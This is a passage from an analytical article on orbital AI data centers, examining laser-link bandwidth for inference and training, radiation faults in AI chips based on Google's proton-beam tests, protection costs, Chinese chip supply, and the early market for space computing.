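An orbital data center may not need links that fast, depending on what it does. Inference, the process by which a trained model answers a question, moves very little data, since a long written answer takes only a few kilobytes. The Beijing university reports that its satellites generate 10 tokens (short pieces of text) per joule of energy. At that rate, a gigawatt would produce 10 billion tokens, or about 320 gigabits, a second, which three links like AIRSAT-02's could carry. Larger models produce fewer tokens per joule and would need less bandwidth, though long documents, pictures and video would need much more.

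Delay isn't a serious problem for most of this work either. A signal takes 2.5 to 11 milliseconds to reach a satellite 750 kilometers up, depending on the satellite's angle above the horizon. Relays to the far side of the world would add less than a tenth of a second. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to finish would hardly notice the delay, but someone steering a robot might.

Van Berkel thinks inference in orbit looks promising if each satellite can run a whole model. A model with a trillion parameters that serves many users now needs a handful of racks, but more efficient chips could bring that down to one. The satellites would then not need to fly in close formation, and the failure of one would affect only its own users. Inference is the most realistic way to sell orbital computing to people on the ground, but it is also the easiest kind of work to do in an ordinary data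 center, so the orbital operator would have to compete on price.

Training requires far more communication. In the usual method, each rack holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. The racks then average their corrections, update their copies and go on to the next batch. Even on the ground, communication takes between 20% and 50% of the time needed to train a model the size of GPT-3. Uploading the text is easier. Fifteen trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes, which would take just over an hour at AIRSAT-02's speed if the link worked equally well upwards.

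To compare the two networks, van Berkel calculates how much data can pass between the two halves of each cluster every second. The figure is 28,800 terabytes for a ground cluster of 8,000 racks and 10 terabytes for a cube of 8,000 satellites, each connected to six neighbors by lasers as fast as Starlink's. Messages would also take about 600 millionths of a second to cross the cube, compared with four millionths in the ground cluster.

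Under van Berkel's assumptions, a trillion-parameter model must move about 4,000 terabytes a second across that line to train at full speed. The satellites could supply 1/400 of that, so their chips would be idle almost all the time. With Google's faster links, they could supply about a quarter of what is needed. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models competitively in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

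The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the racks average their corrections after every million tokens. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for its largest Llama 3 model. At that size the cluster would need only 250 terabytes a second, or 750 if the data had to cross the line three times, as it may in a cube. Google's links could carry either amount, but Starlink's could carry at most 4% of what was needed. So large-scale training in orbit mostly depends on lasers about a hundred times as fast as Starlink's, which nobody has yet shown working between satellites.

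If Orbital Chenguang's modules dock, engineers can connect those within each site with optical cables, as they would on the ground, instead of laser links. This is a much better reason for docking than power or cooling. The company would still need robots to plug in a very large number of cables.

### What radiation does to chips

Radiation damages chips in two ways. Over the years, charged particles, mostly protons in low orbit, leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until its transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure this accumulated dose in rads, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram. A single particle can also cause an immediate error, called a single-event upset, by leaving a trail of charge that flips a bit. The flipped bit may crash the computer or, worse, change a number during a calculation, so that the chip gives a wrong answer without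 warning.

Google tested both effects on Trillium, one of its own AI chips, with a proton beam at a laboratory in California. The researchers expect a chip in a dawn-dusk orbit to receive about 150 rads a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, or 750 over five years. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rads, and nothing failed permanently at doses up to 15,000. If other AI chips are similar, accumulated radiation won't end their working lives.

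Sudden errors are a bigger problem at a large site. The table applies Google's test results to an orbital data center with a million chips.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | One chip in orbit | A million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | about 17 rads | every 6 weeks | every 4 seconds |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rads | every 3.5 months | every 9 seconds |
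| Crash of the chip | 5,000 rads | every 33 years | every 18 minutes |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate one failure in about 3 million answers, which is tolerable for inference, since a language model makes far more mistakes than that for other reasons. They leave the effect on training open, because a wrong number in one chip can spread to every copy of the model when the racks average their corrections.

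The detected errors would also interrupt training. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The same number of Google's chips in orbit would have an uncorrectable memory error every nine minutes. The software would have to save its progress every minute or two unless it could continue without the affected chip. The error rate would be somewhat higher in Orbital Chenguang's orbit, which is 50 to 150 kilometers above the one in Google's design and has more trapped protons.

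Radiation can also cause faults in the circuits around a chip. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a test of a small image-recognition model on a commercial chip with no added protection. All nine faults occurred while a wide proton beam covered the memory and other circuits on the board as well as the chip. A narrower beam aimed at the chip caused none. Software can also miss such faults. In one case, the program was still running, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal.

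### What protection costs

Manufacturers can harden a chip against radiation by changing its materials and circuits. But van Berkel notes that hardened chips are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several generations behind them, which rules them out for large-scale AI computing. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends them only for functions that must not fail. An operator might use them to steer the satellite, for example, and run AI on ordinary chips with other protection.

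Shielding adds relatively little mass to a large satellite. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box around a full server rack would weigh about 240 kilograms. On a satellite like SpaceX's AI1, that is less than 1.5 kilograms per kilowatt. Small satellites need more shielding mass per chip because they have more surface for each chip. Adding thickness helps less and less, since the fastest particles go through the shielding and can produce showers of new ones.

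Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, typically one for every eight bits of data, so that the chip can repair a single flipped bit. Errors in calculations take more hardware and power to catch. A computer can do every calculation three times and accept the majority result, but that triples the chips, power and radiators needed, so a gigawatt site would do a third as much useful work. Doing every calculation twice halves the output and detects an error without showing which answer is right. An operator would therefore repeat only the most important steps and check the rest for implausible results.

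The Chinese company Comospace has kept a computer with industrial-grade chips running on a satellite for more than 1,000 days, according to Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space*. Radiation caused wrong calculations and crashes, which the company's engineers handled with spare parts, error correction and automatic recovery. Xinhua doesn't report how often this happened. Comospace planned to fly a version of the computer with a Chinese GPU in 2026.

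A processor from MetaX, a Chinese GPU maker, reached orbit in July on the satellite that Zhejiang Lab and its partners launched on the same rocket as Chenguang-1. Fei Yuejian (费跃建), a senior vice president at one of the partner companies, said the mission had verified that the GPU worked reliably in orbit. Zhejiang Online published the statement less than 12 hours after launch. At Google's error rate, a chip goes six weeks between wrong results, so half a day in orbit provides almost no evidence of reliability. No beam test like Google's is known to have been published for a Chinese AI chip, though a company could do one on the ground for far less than the price of a satellite.

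### Which chips would fill a gigawatt site

China's chip shortage hardly affects its current satellites. A constellation of 1,000 satellites with eight cards each would need 8,000 cards, a small fraction of what Huawei sells in a year. American export controls also cover many radiation-hardened chips, but that matters less if operators can protect ordinary chips from radiation.

A gigawatt site would need to replace about 200,000 of its original million cards each year if they last five years. That is nearly twice as many as the Huawei site at Horinger probably contains. Operators would need even more cards if radiation forced them to keep spares or check calculations twice. A training run would also need more cards if they were Chinese, and each extra card would add another possible source of error.

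Google's results don't transfer directly to Huawei's or MetaX's chips, because sensitivity to radiation depends on a chip's manufacturing process and circuit layout. Google's researchers report that sensitivity no longer falls steadily with each new generation of chips. If a Chinese chip proved unusually sensitive to radiation, the operator couldn't easily switch to an American one.

### Who pays today

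ADA Space is the best guide to the current market because it has published accounts. About 63% of its revenue in 2025 came from turning satellite data into products such as 3D city models, and nearly all the rest came from building and managing satellites. Its customers include technology companies, government agencies and universities, and its five largest customers provided 78% of its revenue. The company doesn't plan to make running a computing network its main business until 2028, according to Bamboo Works' *Riding on the space fever, Adaspace eyes Hong Kong listing*.

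In March it and an MIIT center that supports small companies opened Prometheus, a cloud platform to sell orbital computing to businesses. Xinhua reports no customers or prices. The Beijing university's service has 100 users who have run jobs, but the university describes it as experimental, and many of the users are probably researchers who wouldn't pay a commercial price.

CAICT nonetheless expects China's space computing industry to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030, more than 350 times ADA Space's 2025 revenue. The estimate is preliminary and may include money spent on building satellites. If it does, the industry could reach that figure even if few customers rent computing power in orbit.

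Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab says there is no hurry to decide what the Three-Body constellation is for. He argues that when people first had electricity, nobody could imagine washing machines or refrigerators. That is reasonable for a non-profit laboratory with a few satellites, but a company that wants to borrow billions of yuan needs to know earlier what its satellites will be used for, because its first repayments would come due before unforeseen uses emerged.

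American companies have found a few early customers. Cowboy Space plans to fly a group of Nvidia's GB200 chips in April 2027 and process weather data under a research agreement with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, according to China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026). The company also says it will run a commercial job for an unnamed AI lab. If the lab pays a normal price for work it could have done on the ground, that small job will be better evidence of demand for a gigawatt site than any amount of satellite image processing.
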